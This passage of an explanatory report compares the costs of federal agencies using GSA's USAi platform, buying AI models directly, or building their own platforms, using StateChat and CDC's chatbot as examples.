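An agency can get many of the same models without USAi, either by buying from the AI companies or by building its own platform.

| Route | Price of the models | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| USAi | What GSA pays and bills on | Platform fee, plus the agency's own approval and privacy review |
| Direct purchase | The negotiated price, such as half of OpenAI's list price | Contracting, approval and upkeep for each supplier |
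| Agency's own platform | The price in the agency's own contracts | Building, approving, staffing and updating the platform |

An agency that buys directly from OpenAI currently pays no access fee, but its staff still have to handle the contract, security approval and upkeep. If the models cost the same either way, USAi is cheaper only when its platform fee is lower than the cost of the work it saves the agency.

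Suppose this work costs $4,000 a month, again an invented figure, when the agency spreads it over the life of the purchase. If model prices are equal, USAi is cheaper at any monthly fee below $4,000. If the direct buyer gets 50% off and the USAi customer pays list price, the USAi customer pays $2,725 more a month for the 1,000 employees' tokens, so the fee would have to be below $1,275. Adding the automated program raises the lost discount to $27,725 a month, and USAi would then cost $23,725 a month more than buying directly, even if GSA charged no platform fee.

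In general, USAi is cheaper when:

Platform fee < cost of the work saved − (list price of usage × lost discount)

The price per token therefore matters most to an agency that uses one company's models heavily, while the fee matters most to a light user.

The cost of the work that USAi saves varies a lot between agencies. Some already have ChatGPT from OpenAI's first OneGov offer, so most of the work is done and USAi can save them little more than upkeep. An agency that wants models from three companies could save more, up to $12,000 a month if the work for each company costs $4,000 a month.

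The comparison could also change when the current agreement ends in December 2028. If OpenAI brought back the monthly fee of $15 per person that it is now waiving, accounts for 1,000 people would cost $15,000 a month even if no one used them. USAi would then look much better, unless GSA's fee had risen by a similar amount.

### StateChat and other agency-run platforms

The State Department has built its own chatbot, StateChat, for sensitive but unclassified information. It uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). In June 2025 the department announced that StateChat would help choose the members of the panels that decide on foreign service officers' promotions. This shows that an agency can use its own tool for much more specific work than drafting emails.

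StateChat's funding gives a rough idea of the cost. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a GSA fund that pays for agencies' technology projects, invested $18.2 million in StateChat, according to TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The investment began in May 2024, and StateChat had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. That is about $294 per user, or just under $12 a month over 25 months.

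*State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) says the fund paid for only part of StateChat, so the real cost was higher. But the $18.2 million also paid for training and guidance, and some of what it bought will stay useful for years. TMF's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI* lists a "repayment status" of 40%, which suggests that the department is paying back at least some of the money.

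State could spread these costs over a workforce of 80,000. The same $18.2 million would come to $18,200 per person at an agency with 1,000 employees, though such an agency would presumably build something much simpler.

Building a platform also takes time. In a July 2026 guide for other agencies, State estimated four to six months for early (alpha) development, another four to six for a wider (beta) test, and four to six weeks for the launch. That makes 9 to 13 months, on top of two or three years of groundwork on data and AI strategy. Smith reports that security approval alone took a year, though State was aiming for the government's high level, which is stricter than the moderate level FHFA reported for USAi's cloud. An agency whose most valuable work involves highly sensitive files may have to build its own platform whatever USAi costs.

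The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, seems to have built a chatbot for much less. More than 10,000 of its staff have held over 3 million chats with it. CDC estimates that the tool has saved $3.7 million in labour and returned $6.27 per dollar spent. If the labour savings make up all of that return, the chatbot has cost about $590,000, or $59 per user and 20 cents per chat. CDC gives no start date for these totals, so they can't be used to calculate a monthly cost to compare with USAi's. CDC says it included the costs of infrastructure, the platform, training and getting staff to use the tool, but it hasn't published the analysis.

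CDC's 41,460 saved hours average only about 50 seconds per chat. One team saved an estimated 5,500 hours by using the chatbot to analyse 4,500 reports from grant recipients. If CDC included that project in its total, it accounted for more than an eighth of the time saved. The benefits of a chatbot may therefore be as uneven as its use, and an agency that cuts off its heaviest users to save money could lose the work that made the tool worth paying for.

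State's figures for time saved are not very reliable. TMF reports an average saving of two hours a week and projects nearly 2 million hours for 2026, worth $94 million. But State's 2025 survey had only 2,706 usable responses, all from employees who chose to take part, and the department said the results were not suitable for statistical inference. People who like a tool are probably more willing to answer questions about it. Regular users who had saved no time complained about the quality of the answers, the time they spent checking them and poor connections to their other systems.

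TMF also reports "98% adoption across global posts", although 62,000 users are 78% of the 80,000 employees it mentions. The 98% may be the share of embassies and offices that use the tool.

Even if these savings are real, they are weak evidence that an agency should build its own platform, because most of them probably come from the models, which the agency could also use through USAi or a direct purchase. The best reason to build is a benefit the other options can't provide, such as access to sensitive internal files.

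An agency with its own platform also has to deal with changes that GSA would handle on USAi. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, State had to replace Claude as the model behind StateChat. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the replacement's training data ended in May 2024, while the Claude version's ended in June 2025. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had to move them to another model by 6 March. USAi customers lost Claude too, but they already had other companies' models on the same platform.

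The State Department now advises agencies to build a shared platform that can hold several tools, rather than build a single chatbot, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). The Energy Department has done something similar with Joulix, a platform that includes an internal chatbot.

An agency could also combine the routes by building its own chatbot and connecting it to USAi's API. The agency would keep control of its files and the tool's design, while GSA would handle the contracts with the AI companies. The agency would still pay for its own developers and security approval, so this makes financial sense only if GSA's platform fee is modest. GSA hasn't announced whether an agency that uses only the API would pay the same fee as one that also uses the chat window and console.
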